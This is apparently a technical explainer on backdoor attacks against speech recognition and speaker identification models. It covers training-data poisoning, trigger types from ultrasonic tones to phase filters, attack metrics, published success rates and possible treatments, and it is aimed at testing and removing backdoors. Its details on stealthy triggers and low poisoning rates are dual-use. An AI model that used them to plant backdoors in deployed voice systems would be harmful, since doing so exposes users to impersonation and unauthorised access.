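# Backdoor attacks on speech recognition and speaker identification: how to test for them, filter them and remove them

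## How speech models are trained, poisoned and scored

A backdoor in a speech model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model give an output the attacker chose in advance when a recording contains a trigger. The trigger can be a particular sound or a particular change to the speech or voice. On ordinary speech, the model works as its owner expects. A voice lock with a backdoor would open for its owner and turn strangers away, but it would also open for any stranger whose recording contained the trigger. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because ordinary test recordings do not contain the trigger.

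Adversarial examples, the better-known attack on neural networks, are inputs with small changes that make an honestly trained model err. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, has to act twice, once before the model is finished and again when it is in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data. This matters when assessing a deployed system, because a trigger that cannot reach the model's input does no harm.

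Research on backdoors began with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a recogniser of US street signs that misread stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a special sticker. The model lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. The backdoor remained after they retrained the model on Swedish signs, and the retrained model performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

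Backdoor attacks on speech models followed within months. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, retrained a published speech recogniser with 96% accuracy without its original training data. The altered model lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on clean recordings and output the attacker's chosen word for every recording that contained the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, then recreated the speech backdoor by a different method, adding 300 triggered recordings of spoken digits to a training set of 3,000. Their model reached 99% accuracy on clean recordings, and the attack worked 77% of the time.

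### Four tasks

A speech command recogniser classifies a short recording as one of a fixed set of words. The spoken-digit recogniser above, for example, has ten. The model computes a score for each word and returns the word with the highest score, so an attacker only needs to make the model associate the trigger with one of those words.

A transcription model turns speech of any content into text. It has no short list of answers, and an attacker might want a whole false sentence, a missing word or plain nonsense. The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate:

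$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

If someone says "turn the heating off tonight" and the model writes "turn heating of tonight", it has dropped one word and replaced another, so the word error rate is two in five, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of words that nobody spoke. It measures general damage to the transcript, but not whether the attacker got the phrase he wanted. Researchers also use it to check that a trigger leaves the speech intelligible. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 test utterances through Whisper, a widely used transcription model, and found a word error rate of 6.48% without its trigger and 6.73% with it.

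In speaker identification, the model chooses which of a fixed set of known speakers is talking. The task is structured like command recognition, with people in place of words. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) worked with 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a large public collection of speech from online video.

Speaker verification decides whether a recording matches one claimed identity. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, divide the work into training, enrolment and recognition. In training, the model learns to turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two recordings of one person and different for two people. At enrolment the user supplies a few recordings. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack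 Against Speaker Verification*, write the rest in two lines. With $f$ for the network that computes embeddings and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the enrolment recordings, the system stores the average

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

and accepts a new recording $x$ if $s(f(x), v) > T$, where $s$ measures similarity and $T$ is a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more impostors, and raising it locks out more genuine users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the two kinds of mistake are equally common, and it does the job for verification that accuracy does elsewhere.

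The enrolled person usually does not appear in the training data, so an attacker has no label for that person to attach a trigger to and has to work through the embeddings instead.

### From sound to numbers

A microphone's signal reaches the model as a list of measurements taken at regular intervals. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate, and a signal with sampling rate $f_s$ can carry frequencies only up to $f_s/2$. Xiong and colleagues use three-second segments sampled 16,000 times per second (16 kHz), so each recording is a list of 48,000 numbers that can represent sound up to 8 kHz. Resampling it to 8 kHz removes everything above 4 kHz. An assessor can use this limit to rule out triggers quickly. An ultrasonic tone at 21 kHz cannot be present at that frequency in 16 kHz audio, though it can be in a system that keeps 44.1 kHz recordings.

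Most models do not read these samples directly. The software first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and works out which frequencies each one contains. Zhai and colleagues use frames of 25 milliseconds, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. At 16 kHz that means 400 samples per frame and a step of 160. The calculation is the short-time Fourier transform. For frame $m$ and frequency band $k$,

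$$X(m,k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n + mH)\, w(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N} = |X(m,k)|\, e^{i\phi(m,k)}$$

where $N$ is the frame length, $H$ the step, and $w$ a window that fades each frame in and out. Every result is a complex number with two parts. The magnitude $|X|$ gives the strength of that frequency in that frame. The phase $\phi$ gives the point in its cycle at which the wave stands. A spectrogram is a picture of the magnitudes, with time along one axis and frequency along the other, and it leaves the phase out.

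Mel features compress the spectrogram further. The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, with finer detail at low frequencies than at high ones. A common version is $\text{mel}(f) = 2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700)$, which gives the lowest 1 kHz of an 8 kHz range about a third of the scale. The software adds up the energy in each mel band and takes the logarithm. Zhai and colleagues keep 40 such values per frame, which reduces a three-second recording from 48,000 numbers to about 12,000.

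Evidence suggests that a model that reads mel features can still respond to a trigger hidden in the phase. Xiong and colleagues built a trigger from a filter that delays some frequencies more than others and, in the ideal case, does not change the strength of any frequency. They tested it on ECAPA-TDNN, a network that takes spectral features as its input. The backdoored network assigned speech with only the altered phase to the attacker's target 99.80% of the time, and speech with only the altered magnitude 0.30% of the time. This is probably because the delay moves some energy into a later frame, which changes the magnitudes in each frame. The paper's filter settings imply a delay of about 12 milliseconds at the most affected frequency, longer than the usual 10-millisecond step between frames. The trigger also worked on RawNet3, a speaker recognition network that reads the raw waveform,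 including its phase. Spectrograms of the triggered speech looked close to the originals, so an assessor who checks only spectrograms may miss the trigger.

### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning plants a backdoor through the recordings from which the model learns. Xiong and colleagues give a definition that fits most attacks on speech. Let $D$ be the clean training set, a collection of pairs $(x, y)$ of a recording and its correct label. The attacker picks a subset $S$, applies a transformation $T$ that inserts the trigger, and attaches the target label $y_t$. The victim then trains, in the normal way, on

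$$D_{\text{train}} = (D \setminus S) \cup \{(T(x), y_t) : (x, y) \in S\}$$

The transformation may add a sound, such as the 220-millisecond click that Fortier and colleagues superimpose, or alter the speech itself. The poisoning rate is the size of $S$ divided by the size of $D$. In some experiments the attacker adds triggered copies and keeps the originals. The digit recogniser had 300 recordings added this way, so the poisoned share is 300 out of 3,300, or 9%.

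The poisoned share can be much smaller. For an attack on a single target speaker, Fortier and colleagues poisoned 1,062 of 124,459 segments (0.85%), all from 250 of the 5,994 speakers. The model then classified 97.49% of recordings with the trigger clicks as the target speaker. Its accuracy on clean speech was 92.14%, against 92.17% for a model without the backdoor, a difference too small for an acceptance test based on accuracy to detect.

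In all these cases the attacker changes the label along with the sound. A reviewer can detect this relabelled poisoning by listening, for example by hearing "stop" on a recording labelled "open". Checking by ear is far harder in speaker identification, where the reviewer would have to know thousands of voices. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the trigger only into recordings that truly belong to the target, so $S$ contains only pairs with $y = y_t$ and every label stays correct. *MASTERKEY* (2023), a study of backdoors in speaker verification, reports that researchers introduced clean-label attacks after the relabelled kind. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because the speech alone already predicts the right label, so training does little to make the model learn the trigger as well. Xiong and colleagues leave a clean-label version of their attack to future work.

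What an attacker can change depends on where he has access. A contributor can change the least. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who uploads a small number of recordings to a crowdsourced collection and knows nothing about the model or the training process. Someone who supplies a whole dataset can do more, and Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who can add, remove or modify any training recording. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training that adapts an existing model to a new use. Access to fine-tuning data may be more useful to an attacker than access to the original data, because fine-tuning sets tend to be small. Five hundred poisoned recordings make up 0.05% of a dataset of one million recordings, but 5% of a dataset of ten thousand.

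An attacker who controls the training or the published model can plant a backdoor without touching the victim's data. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a dataset to an outside firm and accepts the returned model if it is accurate enough on recordings the firm has never seen. An attacker designs the backdoored model to pass this check. They also describe a user who downloads a model from a public repository and fine-tunes it. Liu, Ma and colleagues needed only the model file to alter a speech recogniser. Someone judging a suspect model therefore cannot clear it on the basis of a clean training set unless they also know who trained it and where its starting weights came from.

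### Three measures and a worked example

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test recordings that the model $f$ labels correctly (here $f$ returns a label and not an embedding):

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in \mathcal{T} : f(x) = y\}}{\#\mathcal{T}}$$

with $\mathcal{T}$ for the test set and $\#$ for "the number of". The attack success rate uses only $\mathcal{T}_{nt}$, the test recordings whose true label is not the target:

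$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in \mathcal{T}_{nt} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}}{\#\mathcal{T}_{nt}}$$

The untriggered target rate is the same fraction without the trigger:

$$\text{untriggered target rate} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in \mathcal{T}_{nt} : f(x) = y_t\}}{\#\mathcal{T}_{nt}}$$

If the test involves a filter or added noise $g$, both fractions must include it, with $f(g(T(x)))$ in the first and $f(g(x))$ in the second. In 2018, Liu, Ma and colleagues wrote that an attack is effective if the trigger works, which the first fraction measures, and normal inputs do not set it off, which the second measures. Many later papers report only the first fraction.

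Suppose a company trains a model to recognise ten command words, including "open", from 10,000 recordings, 1,000 per word. An attacker chooses 500 recordings of the other nine words, inserts a trigger into each and relabels them "open", which gives a poisoning rate of 5%. The training set now holds 1,500 recordings labelled "open", and a third of them carry the trigger. A model that ignored the trigger would get those 500 wrong, so training pushes it to learn the rule "trigger means open", which doesn't reduce its accuracy on the other 9,500.

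The test set has 2,000 recordings, 200 for each word, so 1,800 are of words other than "open". The model labels 1,900 of the 2,000 correctly. It labels 9 of the 1,800 as "open" without the trigger and 1,746 with it. The company then tries two filters, hoping that one will remove the trigger.

| Condition (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Untriggered target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
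| No filter | 95% (1,900 of 2,000) | 97% (1,746 of 1,800) | 0.5% (9 of 1,800) |
| Filter A | 17% (340 of 2,000) | 96% (1,728 of 1,800) | 90% (1,620 of 1,800) |
| Filter B | 17% (340 of 2,000) | 96% (1,728 of 1,800) | 5% (90 of 1,800) |

The two filters have the same scores on the first two measures, which alone would suggest that the backdoor survived both. Under filter A, the model labels almost everything "open", and the trigger adds only 6 percentage points. The filter has damaged the speech so badly that the attack success rate no longer measures the backdoor. Under filter B, the errors are spread across the other words and the trigger adds 91 points, so the backdoor is still fully effective. Neither filter is usable, but the company would draw opposite conclusions about whether the trigger survived.

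Clean accuracy gives a partial check when a paper omits the third column. Each untriggered recording wrongly assigned to the target is also an error, so the untriggered target rate cannot exceed the number of errors divided by $\#\mathcal{T}_{nt}$. In the unfiltered case, that limit is 100 out of 1,800, or 5.6%. The attack success rate is therefore unlikely to be misleading when clean accuracy is high, but as clean accuracy collapses, the limit rises until it rules out almost nothing.

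Published definitions also differ, which changes the scores. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* counts all triggered samples, including those that already belong to the target class. Under that definition, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% in the invented test, because the 200 genuine recordings of "open" would count as successes. With 251 speakers, as in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, such a model would score about 0.4%. In the *Fine-Pruning* speech attack, each digit's target was the next digit up, so there was no single target class to exclude.

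For verification, Fortier and colleagues measure the share of trials in which an impostor passes as the victim when the trigger is present. The matching control is the rate at which impostors pass without the trigger. This rate is never quite zero, since a system set to an equal error rate of 5% accepts 5% of impostors. Zhai and colleagues measure the share of enrolments for which at least one of a series of trigger sounds is accepted. As a control, they played the triggers to models trained on unpoisoned speech. Those models accepted a trigger in 0% to 4% of enrolments, against 45% to 63.5% for the poisoned models, which rules out the possibility that the sounds alone fool any verifier, poisoned or not.

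The problem with filter A can also arise in real results. On unfiltered speech, Xiong and colleagues report an untriggered target rate of 0.20% for ECAPA-TDNN, so the attack success rate of 99.70% on that network is sound evidence of a backdoor. When they removed all frequencies above 3.4 kHz, clean accuracy fell from 98.89% to 13.59%, and the attack success rate was 98.92%. They give no untriggered target rate for the filtered speech, and by the ceiling above it could be anything up to about 87%. There is some reason to doubt that the backdoor survived, because their trigger acts most strongly around 4 kHz, which the filter removes. RawNet3 kept a clean accuracy of 94.13% under the same filter, which caps its untriggered target rate near 6%, so its attack success rate of 98.21% shows that its backdoor survived. To find out whether the backdoor in ECAPA-TDNN also survived, someone would need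 to run filtered speech without the trigger through the same model.

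## Choosing the triggers a test must cover

Testers need a trigger to measure an attack success rate, but they rarely know which one the attacker chose for a suspect model. A change of pitch may activate a backdoor that birdsong does not. A test therefore needs to cover the main types of trigger, and published attacks are the best guide to what those are.

Published triggers are either sounds that the attacker adds to the recording or changes to the speech itself, such as its pitch, its speed or the character of the voice. A defender can try to separate an added sound from the speech, but a changed voice contains nothing extra to remove. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can play an added sound while someone else is talking, but needs the recording in advance to change the speech. A voice assistant in a shared room therefore faces mainly added sounds.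 A service that accepts uploaded recordings faces both kinds of trigger, as does any microphone if an attacker can play a prepared recording into it.

Success figures come from tests with different tasks, networks and poisoning rates, so a gap of a few percentage points between two papers means little.

### Added sounds

Koffas and colleagues proposed ultrasonic tones as triggers in 2022. Human hearing ends at about 20 kHz, so a tone above that doesn't change the audible part of the recording. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports attack success rates of 95.32% to 99.33% for such a tone on speech command recognition, with 1% of the training recordings poisoned. The study's ten listeners judged all the triggered samples natural, but the tone is visible in a spectrogram. For speaker identification, *Speed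 Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues) reports success rates of 85.33% to 99.96% at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, and notes that the attack needs recordings sampled at 44.1 kHz.

At lower sampling rates this trigger may not reach the model. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, first published as a book chapter in 2023, tested a 21 kHz tone at a poisoning rate of 5%. The attack success rate was 99.79% on a collection of eating sounds, but 14.58% and 2.45% on two networks trained on spoken commands. Under the chapter's definition of attack success, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on the ten commands, so the tone hardly worked there. A low sampling rate could explain this, but the chapter is inconsistent about the rates. Its description of the data gives 44.1 kHz for the commands and 16 kHz for the eating sounds, while its discussion of the results gives 16 kHz for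 the commands. The 16 kHz figure for the commands is probably right, because it fits the results and Cai and colleagues give the same rate for this collection.

The high success rates that Cai and colleagues report are puzzling, since a 16 kHz recording cannot hold an ultrasonic tone. They may have converted the recordings to a higher rate first, or the tone may have reappeared at a lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. If software reduces a recording to 16 kHz without first filtering out frequencies too high for that rate, a 21 kHz tone appears at 5 kHz, where a model can learn it. However, people can hear 5 kHz, and the listeners noticed nothing odd. An assessor should send the tone through the system's own microphone and conversion software rather than assume that a 16 kHz model is safe from it.

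An attacker who plays a sound while someone is speaking cannot time it exactly. In 2022, Shi and colleagues designed a short environmental sound that works anywhere in the recording. According to Lan and colleagues, Shi's team optimized the sound and trained the model together, placing the sound at a random position each time. This requires control over the training, which an attacker who can only contribute data does not have. The sound takes up a small part of the recording but spreads over many frequencies. Cai and colleagues tested it at a poisoning rate of 1% and measured attack success rates of 92.12% to 98.34%. Their listeners judged none of the samples natural, although Shi and colleagues had described their triggers as unnoticeable.

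Everyday sounds are easier to obtain. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* used rain, a whistle and a bird call as triggers, each as long as the recording. Rain covers a wide range of frequencies, while a whistle covers a narrow one. On spoken commands, the three sounds reached attack success rates of 96.13% to 99.97% at a poisoning rate of 5%, about the same as random noise. A poisoning rate of 2% gave success rates above 90% on both networks. At 5%, a sound lasting a tenth of a second also exceeded 90%, and a version at a tenth of the original amplitude exceeded 85%.

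Sounds of this kind can activate a backdoor without the attacker being present. In DABA, another attack from 2022, the attacker picks the background sound most likely to occur around the target system. Cai and colleagues measured 99.16% to 99.98% for DABA at a poisoning rate of 1%, the highest figures in their comparison. The attacker cannot control when the backdoor activates, and the owner may notice it, because recordings made in the rain, for example, would keep getting the same wrong label. An assessor can look for such a pattern in a system's past errors before running any test.

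Lan and colleagues designed FlowMur for clean-label poisoning by an attacker who has access only to recordings of the target word. The trigger is a short, quiet noise. The team optimised it on a stand-in model until adding it anywhere in a recording pushed the model's prediction towards the target word. FlowMur reached an attack success rate of 99.83% on English commands and 98.29% on Persian football terms, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of that of a model without the backdoor.

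Their 70% poisoning rate is a share of the target word's recordings only, so it looks much higher than the others. With ten words of similar frequency, it amounts to about 7% of the whole training set. The attack success rate stayed above 80% even at a much lower poisoning rate.

Under the same conditions, a whistle at a fixed position reached only 36.17% on English commands, and one at varying positions reached 56.65%. These are far below the 99.94% and 99.97% that a whistle achieved in the 2023 chapter, where the attacker also changed the labels. Relabelling probably explains most of the difference but does not explain all of it, because the chapter also reports more than 90% for one network under clean-label poisoning with 1,000 altered recordings. The whistles in Lan's comparison lasted half the recording rather than all of it, which may explain some of the rest. A low published score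 can therefore result from a weak way of planting the trigger, so it is a poor reason to leave that trigger out of a test.

Lan and colleagues also ran one of the more careful listening tests in this field. Twenty volunteers heard a mix of 70 untouched and 30 triggered recordings and marked each as clean, suspicious or unsure. They called 78.4% of the untouched recordings clean, 68% of those with the FlowMur trigger and 19.5% of those with a whistle at a fixed position. When the FlowMur trigger was louder, they called only 32% clean. The volunteers knew they were looking for backdoors, so a reviewer who isn't expecting any would presumably miss more.

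### Changes to the speech itself

Pitch is the simplest property of a voice to change. Raising it by $n$ semitones multiplies every frequency in the voice by $2^{n/12}$ and leaves the words unchanged. Cai and colleagues combined a higher pitch with a very short high tone, so their trigger is partly an added sound. They placed the tone at the loudest moment of the recording, where the speech masks it. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attack success rates ranged from 90.13% to 96.63%, and listeners judged 98% of the samples natural.

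When Cai and colleagues trained models on the pitch change alone, the attack success rate was 73.09% to 85.65%, and was lower for smaller changes. They also tested models trained on the full trigger with speech that had only the higher pitch. These models still chose the target 65.04% of the time on ten commands and 70.62% on thirty. An assessor who knew nothing about the tone would have had a good chance of finding this backdoor by trying a range of pitch shifts.

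Timbre is the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. Voice conversion software replaces one person's timbre with another's but keeps the words. The conversion changes the balance of frequencies throughout the recording, so there is no single moment or frequency band to inspect. In the same study, attacks using a converted voice as the trigger succeeded 92.32% to 99.61% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and listeners judged every sample natural. VCAttack, a separate 2023 attack, also uses voice conversion.

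Cai and colleagues repeated the attack with five different voices and got success rates of 91.33% to 99.17%. Almost any voice may therefore serve as a trigger. No test can try them all, but it can sample very different voices, and a result that depends strongly on the voice deserves a closer look. In speaker identification, the assessor also needs to run the converted speech through a model known to be clean, because a clean model will also identify the new voice as a speaker it was trained on if the two sound alike.

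A defender can check for a converted voice by using a speaker verification model to test whether a recording's timbre is normal. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pmeta-TLA*, therefore changed the timbre of only some of the sounds in each recording, a method they call timbre leakage. It reached attack success rates of 97.47% to 99.13% on command recognition with 350 to 450 poisoned recordings, which would be roughly 0.5% to 0.7% of the 65,000 recordings they report for the dataset. Converting the whole voice gave similar success with about 50 fewer poisoned recordings. Whether the changed part came at the beginning, middle or end made no measurable difference. Huang and colleagues say the altered recordings sound natural but give no listening scores.

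One model can hold several backdoors, each with its own trigger timbre and target word. In tests where the attacker controlled the training, a model held up to six, with attack success rates of 95.93% to 97.60%. An assessor who finds one trigger should therefore keep testing for others.

Ye and colleagues used the pace of speech as a trigger in two ways. Changing the speed of a recording alters its pace and shifts every frequency by the same factor, so the pitch changes too. Changing the tempo alters the pace but keeps the pitch. In speaker identification, the speed change reached attack success rates of 98.87% to 99.63% at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, and the tempo change reached 98.72% to 99.64% at a rate of 2%. The tempo change is harder to hear. Software that predicts how listeners would rate speech gave more than 3 points out of 5 to 974 clean samples, 913 with a changed tempo and 751 with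 a changed speed.

The rhythm attack by Yao and colleagues (2025) is closely related. Huang and colleagues describe its trigger as speech that is squeezed and stretched in time, while pitch and timbre stay the same. Ye and colleagues expect listeners not to be suspicious, because people vary their pace naturally. For the same reason, an unusually slow talker might set off such a backdoor by accident, so the test recordings for the untriggered target rate should include slow and fast talkers.

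EmoBack (2024) attacks speaker identification using emotional tone as the trigger. Anger or sadness changes pitch, loudness and timing together over the whole sentence, and a listener hears the emotion but has no reason to find it odd. Simple software that raises the pitch or pace would probably not reproduce this trigger, so a test needs recordings of people speaking in several emotional tones, real or acted.

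Modulation triggers impose a slow, regular pattern on the speech. Cai, Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on speaker identification in *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (AAAI 2026), at a poisoning rate of 5%. In the amplitude version, the loudness rises and falls a few times over the recording, and the attack success rate was 94.76% to 97.98%. The frequency version reached 97.05% to 99.23%. They intend it to imitate variations in pitch, but they describe it as multiplying the waveform by a slow wave. That would mostly change the loudness, at a rate that speeds up and slows down. If so, an assessor should look for both triggers in the loudness contour.

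Padding normally lengthens recordings that are too short for a model. PaddingBack uses it as a trigger, changing a few hundredths of a second in one place and keeping the total length the same. The change is hard to see on a spectrogram or in the waveform unless someone marks the place.

The list of possible triggers is open-ended, as two more attacks show. JingleBack's trigger is an audio effect applied to speech, such as that of an electric guitar. When Cai and colleagues tested it at a poisoning rate of 1%, its success rate was 81.06% to 98.45%, but their listeners judged none of the samples natural. CBA, a 2025 attack, uses audio compression as its trigger. It deserves attention because defenders often compress audio to clean it, which could itself activate the backdoor.

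### GDBack: delaying some frequencies more than others

Every change described so far alters how strong the frequencies are at some point in the recording, but other attacks alter the phase. PhaseBack writes fixed phase values into chosen frequencies, and StealthPhase copies in a phase pattern taken from another piece of speech. Both make part of the phase the same in every poisoned recording, so a defender could in principle find these recordings by looking for phase values that repeat across them.

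Xiong and colleagues designed GDBack to avoid such repetition. Its filter is of the type called all-pass, because ideally every frequency passes at full strength. If $X(\omega)$ is the spectrum of the original speech at frequency $\omega$ and $H(\omega)$ is the filter, the triggered speech has the spectrum $Y(\omega) = H(\omega)X(\omega)$, with

$$|H(\omega)| = 1, \qquad \phi_Y(\omega) = \phi_X(\omega) + \phi_H(\omega)$$

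where $\phi$ stands for phase, up to full turns of the cycle. The filter adds the same $\phi_H$ to every recording. Since $\phi_X$ differs from one recording to the next, the final phase $\phi_Y$ differs as well. The poisoned recordings have the change in common, but no fixed pattern.

The effect in time is a delay that depends on frequency, the group delay:

$$\tau(\omega) = -\frac{d\phi_H(\omega)}{d\omega}$$

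GDBack's filter delays frequencies near one centre frequency more than the rest. If the delay $\tau$ were the same at every frequency, the recording would just start a little later.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on two collections, LibriSpeech (people reading audiobooks) and VoxCeleb1 (interviews and other media recordings). On each, they trained ECAPA-TDNN, RawNet3 and x-vector, which, like ECAPA-TDNN, takes spectral features. With the same filter and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate ranged from 94.66% to 99.70% across the six combinations of model and collection. Lower poisoning rates reduced attack success in several combinations, and higher ones increased it little. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.54 percentage points of that of models without the backdoor.

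The separate phase and magnitude tests on ECAPA-TDNN, mentioned earlier, are part of a set of four. Each of the four used 1,000 recordings of speakers other than the target.

| What the network received | Share assigned to the target |
|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.20% |
| Speech with only the trigger's phase change | 99.80% |
| Speech with only the trigger's magnitude change | 0.30% |
| Triggered speech with the phase change reversed | 0.10% |

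The three low figures represent two, three and one of 1,000 recordings, so the differences between them are not meaningful. The last row is the most useful to a defender because it shows that a treatment can disable the backdoor without removing any speech. However, Xiong and colleagues reversed the change using their knowledge of the filter, which a defender would not have.

Guessing the filter is difficult because the delay must be centred near the right frequency. Moving the centre by 500 Hz at test time cut the attack success rate from 98.70% to 0.90% in one direction and 1.50% in the other, and larger shifts cut it to 0%. The strength of the delay mattered less. The attack still succeeded 94.40% of the time at 80% of the training strength and 67.90% of the time at 60%. A delay 40% stronger than the original gave a success rate of 99.90%.

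These figures suggest that a search for this kind of backdoor needs to cover the whole frequency range, because models trained with other centre frequencies also learned the trigger well. Steps of 1,000 Hz would be too coarse, since a backdoor centred halfway between two steps would hardly respond. Finer steps are safer, though Xiong and colleagues give no results for shifts smaller than 500 Hz. At each step, a strong delay is better than a weak one, within limits, because a model may miss a trigger that is too weak.

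### Seven attacks under the same conditions

Most papers report tests of their own attack under their own conditions, but Xiong and colleagues ran seven attacks on the same two collections and three networks, all at a poisoning rate of 5%. This gave six results for each attack. They also used software called UTMOS to predict how listeners would rate the triggered speech from 1 to 5. Clean speech scored 4.08.

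| Attack | Attack success rate, lowest to highest | Average of six | Predicted speech quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch with masking | 99.84% to 100.00% | 99.95% | 1.29 |
| Speed (Speed Master) | 92.59% to 99.93% | 97.86% | 3.53 |
| All-pass filter (GDBack) | 94.66% to 99.70% | 97.00% | 4.03 |
| Fixed phase values (PhaseBack) | 65.34% to 99.12% | 90.58% | 3.92 |
| Amplitude modulation | 61.27% to 97.83% | 83.59% | 3.64 |
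| Phase copied from other speech (StealthPhase) | 59.42% to 95.73% | 76.09% | 3.98 |
| Padding (PaddingBack) | 25.56% to 82.97% | 65.31% | 3.99 |

The two attacks with higher average success than GDBack also have the lowest predicted quality. GDBack combines high success with speech that scores almost the same as clean speech. Two other quality predictors gave similar results, and one scored GDBack's speech slightly above clean speech, at 4.08 against 4.07. All three scores come from software, and Xiong and colleagues did not ask listeners to rate the speech.

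For pitch with masking, software and listeners gave very different ratings. One predictor scored its quality at 1.29, close to the bottom of the scale, and the two others also ranked this attack last. Yet in the 2023 study by Cai and colleagues, ten people judged 98% of such samples natural. Both teams raised the pitch by the same amount, so a stronger trigger does not explain the difference. The listeners heard five samples per attack, each a single word about one second long, whereas the software rated longer pieces of speech. People may also find a voice natural even when the recording is poor. Ten listeners and five samples are too few to show which result is right, and prediction software can be wrong about voices unlike those it was trained on. An assessor should not assume that a reviewer would either hear this trigger or miss it.

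Padding was the weakest attack and the most uneven. On LibriSpeech, its results ranged from 25.56% with RawNet3 to 82.97% with ECAPA-TDNN, its lowest and highest overall. A trigger that is weak against one network can be a serious threat to another, so an assessor has to try it on the model being tested. StealthPhase reduced ECAPA-TDNN's clean accuracy on VoxCeleb1 from 75.09% to 67.19%, a loss that an ordinary acceptance test might reveal.

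Even results for the same attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate differ between papers. For amplitude modulation on RawNet3 with LibriSpeech, Cai and colleagues report 96.62% in their modulation paper, while Xiong and colleagues report 61.27%. For PhaseBack on ECAPA-TDNN with LibriSpeech, the figures are 65.76% in the modulation paper and 99.12% from Xiong and colleagues. The teams may have used different trigger strengths, numbers of speakers or training times. Gaps of more than 30 percentage points make a single published score unreliable for ranking triggers. It is safer to include every kind of trigger that can reach the system and to try each at several strengths.

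### Matching triggers to treatments

The treatment that could remove a trigger depends on which part of the signal the trigger occupies. A filter can remove a trigger outside the speech, such as an ultrasonic tone, without degrading the speech. If the trigger occupies the same frequencies and moments as the speech, the defender has to rebuild the speech or bring it to a common standard, such as a standard pace. Lan and colleagues suggest a neural vocoder, a network that generates a new speech waveform from a compressed description of the sound. They expect it to remove meaningless noise such as their own trigger, but perhaps not whistles or birdsong.

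Some treatments would also remove information the model needs. Converting every recording to one standard voice could remove a timbre trigger from command recognition, but it would also remove the differences between voices that a speaker identification model relies on. Discarding the phase and rebuilding it from a spectrogram may well fail against GDBack, because the delay probably leaves a trace in the spectrogram too. The treatments below are based on where in the signal each trigger is. Only reversing the phase change has had measured success, and the others are possibilities to try.

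| Kind of trigger | Part of the signal it occupies | Treatment that could in principle remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | Frequencies above about 20 kHz | Low-pass filter before any change of sampling rate |
| Short environmental sound | A fraction of a second at any position, many frequencies | Separation of speech from background sound |
| Everyday sound | Part or all of the recording; narrow band for a whistle, wide for rain | Separation of speech from background sound; band filter for a whistle |
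| Optimised noise (FlowMur) | A quiet layer over part of the recording | Noise reduction or a neural vocoder |
| Pitch with masking | All frequencies of the voice, plus a short high tone at the loudest moment | Standard pitch combined with a low-pass filter |
| Converted voice | Balance of frequencies throughout the recording | Conversion to one standard voice (not for speaker identification or verification) |
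| Timbre leakage | Balance of frequencies in some of the sounds | Conversion to one standard voice (not for speaker identification or verification) |
| Speed | Timing and all frequencies together | Standard pace and pitch |
| Tempo and rhythm | Timing only | Standard pace, applied section by section for rhythm |
| Emotional tone | Pitch, loudness and timing across the sentence | New synthesis of the speech in a neutral tone |
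| Amplitude or frequency modulation | Slow pattern across the recording, mainly in loudness | Automatic levelling of loudness |
| Padding | A few hundredths of a second at one place | Cutting or replacing that stretch |
| Fixed or copied phase (PhaseBack, StealthPhase) | Phase of chosen frequencies | Random changes to the phase of those frequencies |
| All-pass filter (GDBack) | Phase, most strongly around one frequency | The reverse phase change, if the defender can find the filter |

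## Testing speaker identification and verification

A successful attack looks different in speaker identification and speaker verification. In identification, the assessor can count how often the model labels triggered audio as the target speaker. In verification, the victim usually isn't one of the labeled speakers in the training data, so a backdoor that works well for identification may have little effect when the same network verifies a new customer.

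### Many targets in one identification model

Most published attacks on speaker identification have a single target. Fortier and colleagues planted backdoors for up to 50 targets in one model, giving each target its own click from an everyday object such as a pen or a keyboard. For each target, they took a separate group of speakers and added the target's click to 20% of the group's segments. They relabelled those segments as the target and left the target's own segments unchanged.

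| Number of targets | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, lowest to highest | Average | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 97.49% | 97.49% | 92.14% |
| 5 | 4.04% | 79.34% to 90.34% | 83.72% | 92.08% |
| 10 | 8.15% | 53.75% to 93.82% | 72.29% | 91.96% |
| 20 | 16.63% | 53.16% to 93.32% | 75.40% | 91.56% |
| 50 | 16.63% | 50.33% to 93.20% | 65.98% | 91.05% |

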